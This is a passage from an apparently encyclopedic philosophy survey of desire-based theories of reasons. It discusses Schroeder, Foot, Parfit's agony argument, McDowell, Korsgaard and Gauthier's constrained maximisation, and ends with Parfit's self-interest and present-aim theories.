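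On this analysis, Ronnie's desire is a background condition that must be in place for the dancing to be a reason, but it is not part of the reason. Schroeder thinks that people who deliberate well think about their reasons, and Ronnie can deliberate well by thinking about the party rather than about himself. Sobel questions this in his 2009 review of *Slaves of the Passions*. A man who reminds himself every morning that he likes coffee before setting off for the café is wasting time, but he isn't deliberating badly. We say that a spark caused a fire and leave out the oxygen because everyone takes it for granted, and perhaps we leave out our desires for the same reason.

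Schroeder also denies that Ronnie's reason comes from a more basic reason to satisfy his desires. A desire-based theorist would have to explain that more basic reason too. She could explain it by a desire to satisfy one's desires, but that would be circular. If she left it unexplained, she would have to admit that one reason rests on no desire. Schroeder avoids this choice by saying that to have a reason is just to stand in this relation to a fact. Hubin made the same kind of move when he compared ends to the basic rule of a legal system.

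Bedke (2008), in *A New Theory of Humean Reasons?*, found a gap in the analysis. Ronnie has a reason to put on his shoes, leave the house and find the dance floor, but the analysis does not easily explain what reason he has to dance once he is there. The reason would have to be a fact that explains why his dancing makes it more likely that he dances. Dancing might serve some further desire, but he might care about nothing else. In that case, the best candidate is that by dancing he makes it the case that he dances, and nobody would give that as a reason. Similarly, if a man wants to rescue his wife from a lake, his reason to rescue her would be that by rescuing her he rescues her.

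A theory that made the desire part of the reason would have less trouble here, since Ronnie could say that he wants to dance. Schroeder might reply that Ronnie really wants something more specific, such as the feeling of moving in time with other people, and that there are informative facts about why dancing would give him that. This will often be true, but Schroeder needs it to be true of every desire, and some people may want to dance without wanting anything more specific.

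### When an action promotes a desire

Promotion is hard to define. Buying a lottery ticket promotes a desire to win even if the ticket loses, so an action seems to promote a desire by making its satisfaction more likely. Philosophers disagree about the baseline for this comparison. Schroeder uses the chance of satisfaction if the person did nothing, Finlay uses the chance if the person had not done that action, and Eden Lin uses the chance just before the action.

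These baselines can give different answers. Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, imagine Bertie, who wants to finish a marathon. There is a 0.88 chance that he will train regularly, a 0.1 chance that he will train sporadically, and a 0.02 chance that he won't train at all. His chance of finishing is 0.95 with regular training, 0.2 with sporadic training and 0.001 with none. Before he starts, his overall chance of finishing is therefore:

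0.88 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.856

Suppose he starts training sporadically, so his chance becomes 0.2. If we count not training as doing nothing, the accounts disagree about whether he has promoted his desire.

| Baseline | Chance of finishing on the baseline | Does sporadic training promote the desire? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing (Schroeder) | 0.001 | Yes |
| Not training sporadically (Finlay) | about 0.93 | No |
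| The chance beforehand (Lin) | about 0.856 | No |

Bertie seems to have some reason to train sporadically, which favours Schroeder. But Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, describe a case in which Schroeder's baseline fails. Austin will get what he wants only if he does nothing for a moment. He plainly has a reason to do nothing, but doing nothing can't raise his chance of success above what it would be if he did nothing.

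They also have a counterexample to Finlay's baseline. Debbie will get what she wants if she presses button A or button B, but not if she presses C. She presses A, but if she hadn't, she would have pressed B. Pressing A doesn't raise her chance of success above what it would have been otherwise, so on Finlay's account she hasn't promoted her desire, even though pressing A guarantees its satisfaction.

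Sharadin and Dellsén respond by dropping the fixed baseline. On their view, an action promotes a desire only relative to some alternative. Sporadic training promotes Bertie's desire relative to no training, but not relative to regular training. Pressing A promotes Debbie's desire relative to pressing C, but not relative to pressing B. When we say simply that buying a ticket promotes the desire to win, we usually mean relative to not buying one.

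Sharadin and Dellsén also doubt that probability is the right measure. Consider an ascetic who desires that none of his desires be satisfied. Satisfying this desire would mean that one of his desires was satisfied, so the probability of satisfying it is zero whatever he does. Yet he seems to have a reason to take a pill that would frustrate most of his other desires. They therefore ask how well the world would fit the desire in each possible outcome, and weight each degree of fit by the outcome's probability. Lin thinks the ascetic's reason comes from a different desire, to have as few satisfied desires as possible. That is a more natural description of most such people, but it doesn't rule out someone who has only the first desire.

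The contrastive view handles Bertie and Debbie well, and a desire-based theorist can accept it. But it makes Schroeder's project harder. To show that everyone has moral reasons, he needs it to be easy for an action to promote a desire.

### Too many reasons

Schroeder's claim that people have a reason to eat their cars, which contain iron, follows directly from his analysis, and so do stranger results. Bedke points out that laws of nature help to explain why actions have the effects they do, so on that analysis the law of gravity is often among a person's reasons for pouring a drink.

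Schroeder explained the car case by saying that such reasons are real but too weak to be worth mentioning. That explanation is less plausible for someone who wants above all to count blades of grass. On the usual view, which Schroeder calls Proportionalism, a reason weighs more the stronger the desire behind it and the better the action promotes that desire, so the grass-counter would have a very weighty reason to go on counting.

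So Schroeder rejects Proportionalism. He holds that a reason's weight is the weight it is *correct* to give it in deliberation, and that correctness depends on further reasons of the right kind. Suppose someone offers Ronnie a thousand pounds to ignore a friend's pain when he decides what to do tonight. The offer gives Ronnie a reason to ignore the pain, but it doesn't make the pain matter less. In the book, the reasons of the right kind are those that everyone who deliberates must share. The grass-counter's passion is peculiar to him, so it can't make his reason weighty.

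Sobel argues in a review that a Humean can't easily give up Proportionalism. Suppose you have a 50% chance of getting what you want. Action A would make it 49% and action B would make it 51%. On Schroeder's account, you have no reason to do A and some reason to do B. If you started with a 48% chance instead, both actions would promote your desire, and Schroeder's account of weight could in principle favour A. But it is very hard to believe that A could become the better choice just because your starting chance was lower.

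Sobel also argues that if a person prefers avoiding death to avoiding torture, a Humean should say she has more reason to avoid death. Schroeder can deny this only by starting from her separate desires to avoid death and to avoid torture, and ignoring which she cares about more.

The argument about probabilities shows that a better chance of satisfying a given desire gives a stronger reason. It doesn't show that weight increases in exact proportion, as Proportionalism requires, or how to weigh different desires against each other. The argument from preferences is more damaging. If what people care about most has no bearing on what they have most reason to do, then, as Sobel puts it, the passions are "masters who offer little or no guidance". Sobel also finds it hard to understand why Schroeder lets a person's actual desires settle whether that person has a reason but not how much the reason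 weighs.

### Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He is not misinformed, and his desires don't conflict. Suppose also that sparing his victims would serve nothing he wants. A desire-based theory then seems to imply that he has no reason not to torture them and, worse, that he has a strong reason to torture them. *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010) uses the example of a man deciding whether to torture a puppy. It recommends attacking what desire-based theories positively endorse, because a complaint about missing reasons seems to count equally against nihilists.

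*Hypotheticalism*, by McPherson, describes Schroeder's ambitious reply in the book. Schroeder loosens what counts as promoting a desire until every possible agent has some desire that acting morally would promote, rather than looking for one desire that everybody shares. Knowing the truth, for instance, is useful for almost anything a person might want. If concern for other people were similarly useful, even Caligula would have a reason to show it. On Schroeder's view, that reason could be weighty even though the concern would serve his desires only slightly.

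But a very loose promotion relation also supplies reasons for everything else. If nearly any action slightly promotes at least one of each person's desires, then everyone shares a reason to be cruel as well as a reason to be kind. McPherson calls this an explosion of reasons. Schroeder's account of weight would then fail, because it depends on the reasons that all deliberators share. If they shared reasons to do everything, including reasons to give each consideration any possible weight, no reason would be weightier than another.

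In *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy* (2010), Schroeder admits that promotion has to be loose enough to produce moral reasons and strict enough to avoid an explosion of reasons. He writes, "I honestly don't know if this tightrope walk can be carried off". He also retreats from the claim that almost any desire can ground moral reasons, and suggests instead that there need only be some desire that every *moral agent* has, such as a desire for esteem or a desire not to be despised. Other people have reason to expect us not to be cruel, and anyone who cares about living up to their legitimate expectations has a reason not to be. Schroeder notes that young children and some animals act for reasons, although moral reasons may not apply to them, or not with full force.

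This theory is more believable, but it no longer answers the objection. If Caligula doesn't care what anyone thinks of him, he is not a moral agent in this sense, and the theory gives him no reason to stop. Even the original reply is odd. Most people think Caligula should stop because torture hurts his victims, not because stopping would slightly help him get something else. Schroeder can say that the victims' pain is the reason and that Caligula's desire stays in the background. But Sobel doubts that this would satisfy someone who thinks the reason doesn't come from desires.

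Another possible reply is that Caligula can't be coherent. Julia Markovits argues in *Moral Reason* that immoral action is necessarily incoherent or inconsistent, and Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, tries to show where her argument can be resisted. If Markovits is right, desire-based theorists could explain everyone's reasons to be moral. But Caligula's desires don't conflict in any obvious way as the case describes them, so the argument would have to find a conflict that isn't in the description.

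Many desire-based theorists accept that Caligula has no reason to stop. They think we feel sure that he has one because we condemn what he does. As with the madman and his button, we can condemn him and try to stop him without thinking that he has made a mistake about his reasons. Sharon Street adds that nobody we have ever met is like Caligula. Cruel people in real life nearly always care about something that their cruelty damages, so we naturally assume that he does too.

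This position is consistent, and it may be the best one for a desire-based theorist. Its drawback is that if Caligula acts wrongly without having any reason to act otherwise, then an action's wrongness need not be a reason for a person to avoid it, as Philippa Foot once concluded.

### Future agony

Parfit's agony argument is meant to be harder to dismiss, because people who doubt that everyone has a reason to be moral rarely doubt that everyone has a reason to avoid agony. It runs as follows:

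1. If something I could avoid would cause me agony later, I have a reason now to avoid it.
2. I might have no desire now to avoid this later agony, even after ideal deliberation, and avoiding it might serve none of my other present desires.
3. Desire-based theories imply that I would then have no reason now to avoid it.
4. So these theories are false.

The argument has to concern *future* agony. Parfit thinks that a sensation counts as agony only if the person intensely dislikes it, and a person in agony normally wants it to stop, so desire-based theorists can explain why he has a reason to make it stop. But he may know that he will be in agony next month, and will then want it to stop, without caring about this today. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* gives a less exotic example, of a fearless young person who answers "I couldn't care less" when told that a fall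 could mean life in a wheelchair.

A desire-based theorist might say that such a person hasn't properly imagined the pain. Sobel agrees that a vivid impression of it would end most people's indifference, but grants that it might not end everyone's. Michael Smith argues instead that a person who cares about present agony but not future agony is drawing an arbitrary line, and that his desires would be more unified without it. Parfit replies that we can call the line arbitrary only if we already think that what agony is like gives people a reason to care about it.

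Sobel's own answer is that ideal deliberation includes what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle, which says that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help yourself get it. The principle doesn't direct anyone to care about agony, chocolate or other people. It applies only when a person will care about something for no further reason, so Sobel thinks it is in the spirit of the view that the passions set our goals. Parfit might object that the principle restricts what people may end up wanting, which a purely procedural rule shouldn't do. Sobel points out that the requirement to have transitive preferences also does this, and everyone counts it as procedural.

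If Parfit insists that a theory with this principle is no longer subjectivist, Sobel advises subjectivists to give up the label. Their theory would still trace every reason to concerns that people have no reason to have. This seems the right response to a dispute about a word, but the principle has other problems.

A problem arises when people expect to change for the worse. If I know I will become vicious and want to torture people, do I have a reason now to buy the equipment? Sobel sets aside cases in which a person's present values oppose his future ones. He adds that Parfit can't use such cases to limit the principle, because Parfit thinks my future agony gives me a reason now whatever I think of the person I will become. That is a fair reply to Parfit, but it doesn't settle what a subjectivist should say about the torturer.

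Subjectivists also face a puzzle about desires that never come to exist. Suppose Ruth avoids an agonising toothache next month by seeing a dentist today. If her reason to go came from her future desire for the pain to stop, it came from a desire she will never have, because she never gets the toothache. A subjectivist can say that her reason comes from the desire she *would* have had if she had stayed at home. But people would have all sorts of desires if they acted differently, and most of these don't seem to give them reasons now. In the abstract of *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons* (2020), Lin concludes that subjectivists can't use future desires to escape the agony argument without accepting something otherwise implausible.

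I think Sobel shows that a theory can base all reasons on people's concerns and still usually require them to look after their futures. But on such a theory, a person's present desires, however well informed and coherent, no longer settle what she has reason to do.

### Radios and chocolate

Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing good in having them on. The example raises a more basic challenge to desire-based theories. Hubin answered that a disposition alone does not amount to a value, and other desire-based theorists can similarly say that a desire requires more than a disposition.

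Fehige ties desire to pleasure at the thought of a thing, a view he traces back through Mill and Hobbes to Aristotle. The thought of a radio playing in an empty room doesn't please Quinn's man, so on this view he doesn't desire it, and Fehige can agree that he has no reason to turn the radio on. Schroeder takes a desire to be a motivating state that also makes certain facts salient to a person. If switched-off radios draw the man's attention in the right way, Schroeder would have to say that he has a reason to turn them on. He could add that the reason is tiny, like the reason to eat the car.

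Fehige's answer is the more convincing. But if the thought of playing radios does delight the man, a value-based theorist may say that his reason comes from his enjoyment rather than his desire, as Parfit says about Ronnie's dancing.

Matters of taste provide the best reply to this charge. People have a reason to choose whichever flavor of ice cream they prefer. Parfit himself says that we have no reasons to like or dislike sensations such as tastes, and that it is good to have them because we like them. Sobel argues in *Pain for Objectivists* (2005) that neither Parfit nor Scanlon can plausibly explain these reasons without basing them on desires.

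Parfit answers that a liking is not a desire. We can want something in the future, but we can like only a sensation we are having now, and likings, unlike desires, can't be fulfilled. Sobel replies that this distinguishes likings only from certain other desires, such as the desire to be free of a sensation one dislikes. More importantly, a liking is still a favourable attitude that we have no reason to have. If some of our reasons come from attitudes like that, then the two sides disagree most deeply over how many do.

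Tanyi (2010), in *Sobel on Pleasure, Reason, and Desire*, examines how likings bear on the old objection that desires rest on reasons and can only pass them on. A liking for chocolate rests on no reason, so if likings are desires, the objection fails. But the example supports only a hybrid theory, on which some reasons come from people's attitudes and others don't. People readily accept that a taste for chocolate gives someone a reason, because there is nothing wrong with eating chocolate. If Caligula likes the sound of screaming in the same way, a pure desire-based theorist has to say that his taste gives him a reason too.

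## Whether moral requirements depend on what the agent wants

If all reasons come from desires, Caligula may have no reason to spare his victims. Yet most people think he ought to spare them regardless of what he wants. Many philosophers infer from this that morality has an authority that doesn't depend on desires. Philippa Foot rejected this inference.

### Kant's two kinds of imperative

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant divides imperatives, his term for statements of what someone ought to do, into two kinds. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as a means to something the person wills or might will. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, without reference to any further end.

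Hypothetical imperatives include rules of skill, which can serve good or bad ends. Kant remarks that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are equally good as means, since each achieves its purpose perfectly. Hypothetical imperatives also include advice about how to be happy, which recommends actions only as means to happiness. This advice is uncertain because people don't know exactly what would make them happy. Wealth may bring envy and worry, and a long life may be miserable.

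The same words can express a hypothetical or a categorical imperative. "You ought not to make a deceitful promise" may be advice about your own interests, meaning that you will lose your credit if people find out. If it means that such a promise is wrong in itself, it is categorical. Kant adds that we can't tell from someone's conduct which imperative moves him, because a secret fear of disgrace may influence him even when he seems to act on principle. But he thinks the difference matters, because giving up the end frees us from a hypothetical imperative but not from a categorical one.

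### Foot's comparison with etiquette

Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) accepts that moral judgments apply to people regardless of what they want. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train to get home and then learn that he isn't going home, we take back our advice, but we don't take back a moral judgment when we learn that the person doesn't care about acting morally and has nothing to gain by it.

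But etiquette works the same way. People should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, and this rule applies even to someone who thinks it's nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room needn't apologise on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow. Yet we don't think these rules automatically give the sceptic or the departing member a reason to comply. So a requirement can apply to everyone without giving everyone a reason to obey it, and Kant's followers have to show that morality does both.

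People often say that we simply "have to" do what morality demands. Foot finds no ordinary sense of these words that fits. A man has to go along if strong men drag him, someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or get worse, and a nurse has to make her rounds because she accepts the job. But moral requirements are supposed to bind people without force, penalties or prior acceptance. Foot suspects that talk of their binding force reflects only a feeling that strict moral teaching produces. People can feel as if they are falling when they aren't, and perhaps they can also feel bound when they aren't.

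Foot concludes that someone who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He needn't be irrational either, because she thinks people act irrationally only when they frustrate their own ends or act against their interests. Even in 1972 she wasn't strictly an instrumentalist, because she still held, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) points out, that everyone has reason to look after their interests, whatever they want.

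Foot denies that her view makes morality selfish. Kant thought that people who don't act from duty act for their own happiness, but a person can care directly about other people's suffering and want to help. Foot thinks this is enough for charity. Justice is more complicated because it has no single end, but someone might act justly because he loves truth and liberty and wants everyone treated with a certain respect.

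Foot thinks that, morally, people who don't care about such things should start caring, but that this "should" gives them no reason by itself. In a passage that *Subjectivism and Blame* (2020) quotes, she says that "one ought to be moral" is a tautology if the "ought" is a moral one, and that otherwise it has to relate morality to some other system, such as prudence. She finds this less alarming than her critics do. During the siege of Leningrad, only the citizens' devotion to their city stood between them and the German army, and they weren't troubled that this devotion was optional. She suggests that moral people might also think of themselves as volunteers.

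*Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst 2022) takes from D. Z. Phillips the reply that people can resign from a club but not from morality. This doesn't answer Foot, because people can't resign from etiquette either, and a man who despises good manners is still rude when he breaks them. A better reply is that moral rules protect people from things like agony, while a rule about invitations protects hardly anything. If anything gives people reasons regardless of what they want, agony is a good candidate. Foot's comparison with etiquette doesn't rule this out, but it shows that we can't establish it from how people use the word "should".

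### Why Foot changed her mind

Foot gave up this view in her book *Natural Goodness* (2001). She explains why in *Rationality and Goodness* (Foot 2004), using a letter that a farm boy from the Sudetenland wrote to his parents in February 1944. He and a friend had refused to join the SS and were about to die for it. He wrote that they would rather die than stain their consciences with such horrors. Foot thinks that his choice was rational and that neither a theory based on present desires nor one based on self-interest can explain why. He still wanted to live, and it would be special pleading to insist that remorse would have made his life worse than death.

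A desire-based theorist can answer that the boy wanted to live but wanted even more not to take part in atrocities. Foot objects that this makes any choice rational just because someone made it. Her objection isn't quite fair, since a person can give in to fear and act against what he cares about most. A boy who knew what the SS did and joined without a qualm is a harder case for the theorist.

Foot's main argument comes from Warren Quinn. Philosophers usually start with a theory of practical rationality and then try to show that moral action satisfies it. Quinn asked why practical rationality would matter so much if it could permit or even require disgraceful actions. Foot concludes that we should reject any theory that implies acting justly can be irrational. She doesn't think moral considerations always outweigh other considerations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,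 her later view allows someone to break a trivial promise for an unexpected chance to fulfil a long-cherished desire.

An instrumentalist can reply that practical rationality isn't the supreme virtue Quinn assumed it was. If it is more like cleverness, it is no surprise that wicked people can have it. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Foot, Voorhoeve (2009) suggests that pursuing their ends consistently matters to people because the ends are their own. Foot answers with the example of a young smoker who doesn't care whether he gets lung cancer in twenty years. Most people think he is being silly, so they must think practical rationality involves more than pursuing what one cares about now. Foot then challenges her opponents to explain why practical rationality includes prudence but not justice.

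This is a good objection to the view that reason requires self-interest but not morality, which Foot herself held in 1972. But it doesn't work against an instrumentalist who denies that the smoker is irrational.

*Natural Goodness* explains why prudence and justice belong together. Foot thinks we judge living things by what their kind needs. A peacock without a colourful tail is defective because he can't attract a mate, while a blue tit without its patch of blue would merely be unusual. People need to be able to look ahead, control their appetites and rely on one another's promises. Foot therefore thinks someone who ignores the reasons these needs provide has a defective will, much as an owl may have defective eyesight.

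Levy (2009), in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, objects that Foot's theory may explain some kind of goodness but is not an adequate foundation for practical rationality. The amoral man can agree that he is a defective human being, just as he agreed that he was a villain, and still ask why he should care. Foot thinks he is asking for a reason where reasons come to an end. Hubin, however, says that reasons come to an end with people's desires.

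Foot also denies that good choices are simply those that promote survival and reproduction. She thinks infertility is a defect but choosing not to have children needn't be. This avoids some absurd results, but it means we have to judge what is worth choosing before we can say what a human being needs, and the amoral man may not accept those judgments.

### Seeing what a situation requires

In *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978), John McDowell replied to Foot's original paper, arguing that a moral reason need not depend on a desire, because a person's understanding of a situation can be enough to move her to act. In Bakhurst's example, someone sees that her words have embarrassed a man and takes this as a reason to apologise. On the usual Humean account, she combines a neutral belief that he is embarrassed with a separate desire not to hurt people. McDowell agrees that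 she wants to apologise, but thinks she wants to because she sees that the situation calls for an apology.

On this view, a callous person who feels no need to apologise doesn't see the situation as a virtuous person does. McDowell also thinks that, for a virtuous person, moral requirements "silence" competing considerations rather than outweigh them. In this situation the awkwardness of apologising is no reason against it, so she doesn't count it as even a small one. Silencing can't mean that competing desires disappear, since the farm boy still wanted to live. McDowell can say that the boy didn't regard this desire as a reason to join the SS.

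McDowell claims only that the callous person fails to notice a reason, not that he is irrational. But a cruel man may know how embarrassed his victim is and enjoy it. McDowell has to say that the cruel man doesn't see the embarrassment as a kind person would. A Humean will agree, and say this is because the two people care about different things. McDowell seems right that a kind person doesn't need a further desire to be kind, but it is less clear that what she sees is also a reason for the cruel man.

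### Whether moral talk is mistaken

J. L. Mackie's *Ethics* (1977) and Richard Joyce's *The Myth of Morality* (2001) draw a more radical conclusion. They think that moral judgments claim an authority that nothing has, so these judgments are false. Philosophers call this an error theory. Joyce's version goes roughly as follows:

1. If someone morally ought to do something, she ought to do it whatever she wants.
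2. If she morally ought to do something, she has a reason to do it.
3. So if there are moral requirements, people have some reasons that don't depend on what they want.
4. There are no such reasons.
5. So there are no moral requirements.

In 1972 Foot rejected the second step. McDowell rejects the fourth, as Foot later did. A philosopher can also reject the first and hold that moral obligations themselves depend on desires. Ventham, in *Morality without Categoricity*, argues that a person's obligations are necessarily connected to her desires, and that this conflicts less with common sense than philosophers have thought. She denies that this view leads to relativism or to an error theory.

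Foot and the error theorists disagree partly about what words mean. When people stopped believing in magic, they concluded that there were no witches, not that witches were ordinary women. But they still believed in the sun after learning that it doesn't go round the earth. Joyce thinks that authority is as essential to morality as magic is to witches, but Foot thinks we could give up the illusion of special authority and keep moral judgments.

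Both ways of speaking leave the amoral man with no reason to be moral unless it serves his desires or interests. Joyce doesn't recommend cruelty either, and suggests that we might keep using moral language as a useful fiction. The fourth step is the important one for instrumentalists, but as Hampton showed, they can't defend it with Mackie's objection to categorical norms and also keep a means-end norm that binds everyone.

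### Whether the authority is real

Rationalists such as Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard think that people have moral reasons that don't depend on their desires. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel starts from the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" If a stranger stands on your foot and won't move, you resent it as well as dislike it, because you think your pain gives him a reason to move. But being yours doesn't make the pain special, since you are one person among others who are equally real. So if you are standing on someone else's foot, his pain gives you a reason to move.

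Foot answered arguments of this type by saying that a man can consistently want others not to do to him what he does to them. If he thinks the stranger has no reason to move, he can shout or push without resentment. Nagel's argument therefore works against most people, because they do feel resentment and think it justified, but not against someone willing to give up the thought that others have reason to consider him.

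In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) reconstructs an argument of Kant's that starts from decision-making rather than resentment. When we decide what to do, we have to think of ourselves as free, so we can't regard anything outside our own will as settling our decision. But the will is a kind of cause, so it has to act on some law. A law from outside the will would bind us only on some condition. For example, a law against false promises that rested on God's commands would bind only those who had to obey God. A free will therefore has to act on principles that are laws in themselves, which Kant takes to be principles that hold for every rational being. The categorical imperative is the requirement to act on such principles.

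Kant thought he had to explain how the categorical imperative could motivate us, whereas hypothetical imperatives could rely on what we already want. Korsgaard rejects this contrast because she thinks neither kind of imperative gets its authority from a desire.

The argument's weak point is the move from freedom to a law for everyone. A person might reject every outside authority, adopt the principle of doing whatever best serves his own ends, and even accept that everyone else may act on the same principle. Kant would say that he can't consistently will this, because he will sometimes need other people's help. But someone confident in his own strength might be willing to risk going without that help.

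### Getting morality out of self-interest

David Gauthier tried to avoid these disputes in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by arguing that means-end rationality itself gives people reason to keep fair agreements. He didn't assume that people care about one another.

Suppose two collectors agree to exchange stamps by post. Each can send the stamps or cheat by sending worthless paper. The numbers show how well each outcome serves your ends:

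| | The other sends stamps | The other sends paper |
|---|---|---|
| You send stamps | 3 | 0 |
| You send paper | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the other collector does, you do better by cheating. But if both of you cheat, you each get 1 instead of 3. Philosophers and economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A straightforward maximiser always cheats here. A constrained maximiser sends the stamps if she expects the other person to do so, and otherwise cheats. Gauthier argues that constrained maximisers do better because people can often tell what others are like, though not perfectly.

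To test this, suppose that half of a large population is constrained and that people meet at random, once each. When two constrained agents meet, there is a 90% chance that they recognise each other and both send stamps. Otherwise they both cheat. When a constrained agent meets a straightforward maximiser, there is a 10% chance that she wrongly trusts him and he exploits her. Otherwise they both cheat. Their average results are:

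Constrained: 0.5 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.85

Straightforward: 0.5 × (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2

If both chances are 50%, the result is reversed:

Constrained: 0.5 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.25

Straightforward: 0.5 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 2

When half the population is constrained, constrained agents do better only if recognition is more than two and a half times as likely as exploitation. If only one person in twenty is constrained, they do slightly worse even when the chances of recognition and exploitation are 90% and 10%, averaging 0.995 against 1.02. Gauthier's argument therefore gives people a reason to be trustworthy where enough others already are, but it offers less to someone surrounded by cheats. Gauthier also assumes that pretending to be constrained is difficult, since a successful impostor would do best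 of all.

Many critics object that Gauthier's morality protects only those who have something to trade. A constrained maximiser has no reason to restrain herself towards people whose cooperation is useless to her. Gauthier accepted that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. He added a rule against improving one's own position by making others worse off, but a powerful person may do better by ignoring it. The farm boy had nothing to gain from his potential victims, whereas the SS could spare his life.

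Critics also doubt that an act is rational just because it comes from a rational disposition. When a constrained agent seals her envelope, she would still serve her ends better by sending paper, even if she is right to trust the other collector. Gauthier replied that if it is rational to be disposed to keep agreements, it is rational to keep them. In Derek Parfit's counterexample, based on an idea of Thomas Schelling's, an armed robber threatens a man's family to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational and therefore immune to threats. It is rational for him to take the drug, but the mad things he then does are still irrational.

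Gauthier's principle also seemed to make it rational to carry out a disastrous threat that had failed to deter anyone, if making the threat had been a good bet. He later tried to distinguish threats from agreements by comparing how the person ends up with how she would have fared had she never made the threat or agreement. She is better off if she keeps a good agreement, but worse off if she carries out a failed threat. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on whether the whole plan was worthwhile, not on whether the remaining step serves the person's ends. An instrumentalist who adopts it therefore needs a rule about sticking to plans, like the one that Jeremy, the wandering student, broke.

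Even with such a rule, Gauthier can't give morality the authority that Kant wanted. His constrained agent doesn't have to calculate whether she will lose other people's trust each time she makes a promise, but she has reason to be honest only because honesty helps her get what she wants. Someone who didn't need other people's cooperation would have no such reason.

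## Whether rationality requires concern for one's own future

Foot challenged her opponents to explain why practical rationality includes prudence but not justice. A consistent instrumentalist has to answer that it includes neither. Suppose Ruth, at thirty, knows that she will want a decent pension at seventy but doesn't care now whether she gets one. If saving would serve nothing she wants now, she can spend everything she earns without neglecting the means to any of her ends. Being comfortable at seventy will become one of her ends, but the means-end requirement applies only to ends she has now.

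Most people care about their futures, so they have ends that saving would serve. The dispute is whether someone who doesn't care is making a mistake.

### Why prudence needs more than means and ends

Many economists and philosophers think prudence is simply means-end rationality applied to all of a person's desires at once. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, argues that they are confused. She uses "egoism" for the view that reason directs people to satisfy their own desires as much as possible overall. Egoism requires people to aim at the greatest overall satisfaction and to prefer it to any particular thing they want, whereas the means-end requirement doesn't direct anyone to have a particular end.

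An egoist may reply that overall satisfaction isn't a further end, since it consists of ends people already have. Korsgaard compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument that the general happiness is desirable because each person desires his own. The greatest total happiness may require someone to give up his share. Similarly, the most satisfying life for Ruth may leave no room for sailing round the world, even if she wants that most today. She can then ask why she should give it up for the sake of her overall satisfaction.

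Another reply is that people who are thinking clearly don't really want things that would damage their happiness. A woman who mistakes vinegar for vodka doesn't really want to drink what is in her glass, and perhaps an addict doesn't really want heroin. Korsgaard finds this picture of human desire "not only false but hilarious". If it were true, nobody could knowingly be imprudent. People would only make factual mistakes, like the woman with the vinegar, and a principle of prudence would require nothing of them.

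Suppose a man fears the dentist's drill more than the toothache it would prevent, so his stronger desire is to stay at home. If he goes because going is better for him overall, then in Korsgaard's view that thought must be able to motivate him by itself, just as Kant believed the thought of duty could. Egoism therefore depends on the kind of motivation that many egoists find mysterious in morality.

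Korsgaard's argument succeeds against anyone who tries to derive prudence from the means-end requirement. It also causes some trouble for instrumentalists who make no claims about prudence. If they say that people should do what serves their present ends *on the whole*, they too are asking people to sacrifice some ends for others. Korsgaard calls this the requirement of balancing and points out that it is not selfish. Instrumentalists probably need a requirement like this, but they can limit it to the ends a person has now.

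### Two theories about whose aims count, and when

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, separates two views that are easy to confuse. According to the first, the self-interest theory, each person has most reason to do whatever would make his life go as well as possible, and it is irrational for him to do what he believes will be worse for him. The theory leaves open whether a good life consists of happiness, fulfilled desires, or things such as knowledge that are good for people whether or not they want them. But every part of a person's future counts equally. Next year's pain may matter less if it is less likely, but not merely because it is a year away.

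According to the present-aim theory, a person has most reason to do what best serves the aims she has now. Parfit distinguishes three versions:

- On the instrumental version, she has most reason to do what would best fulfil her actual present desires.
- On the deliberative version, what counts is what she would want now if she knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences.
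- On the critical version, some desires may be irrational in themselves and others may be rationally required. If her desires pass this test, she has most reason to do what would best fulfil them.

The first two are desire-based theories. The critical version, which Parfit accepts, allows reason to assess final ends, so instrumentalists have to reject it.

Serving one's present aims differs from living for the moment, because present aims can concern the future. Suppose Ruth is in agony that will stop for ever in one minute. If she presses a button, it will stop at once but return a few minutes later and last for fifty years. If all that mattered were her present state of mind, she should press the button. The present-aim theory doesn't imply that she should, because Ruth, like almost everyone, wants *now* to avoid fifty years of agony.

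The two theories do conflict when people care about something more than their own good. Parfit imagines choosing a painful death to save several other people. He knows that if he refused he would have a good life, untroubled by remorse, but he cares more about their survival than his own. The self-interest theory implies that his choice is irrational, and so is that of an artist who knowingly makes her life worse to paint a masterpiece. These verdicts are hard to believe, as instrumentalists and most of their opponents agree.

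### Reasons for me and reasons for me now

Parfit's main argument against the self-interest theory develops a question that the philosopher Henry Sidgwick put to egoists. Sidgwick thought that if a utilitarian has to explain why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, we can ask an egoist why he should "sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future." Sidgwick connected the question with Hume's doubts about whether there is a lasting self. Parfit thinks the question has force whatever we believe about the self, and calls his version the appeal to full relativity.

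| Theory | Do reasons depend on who is acting? | Do reasons depend on when? |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial benevolence | No | No |
| Self-interest theory | Yes | No |
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes |

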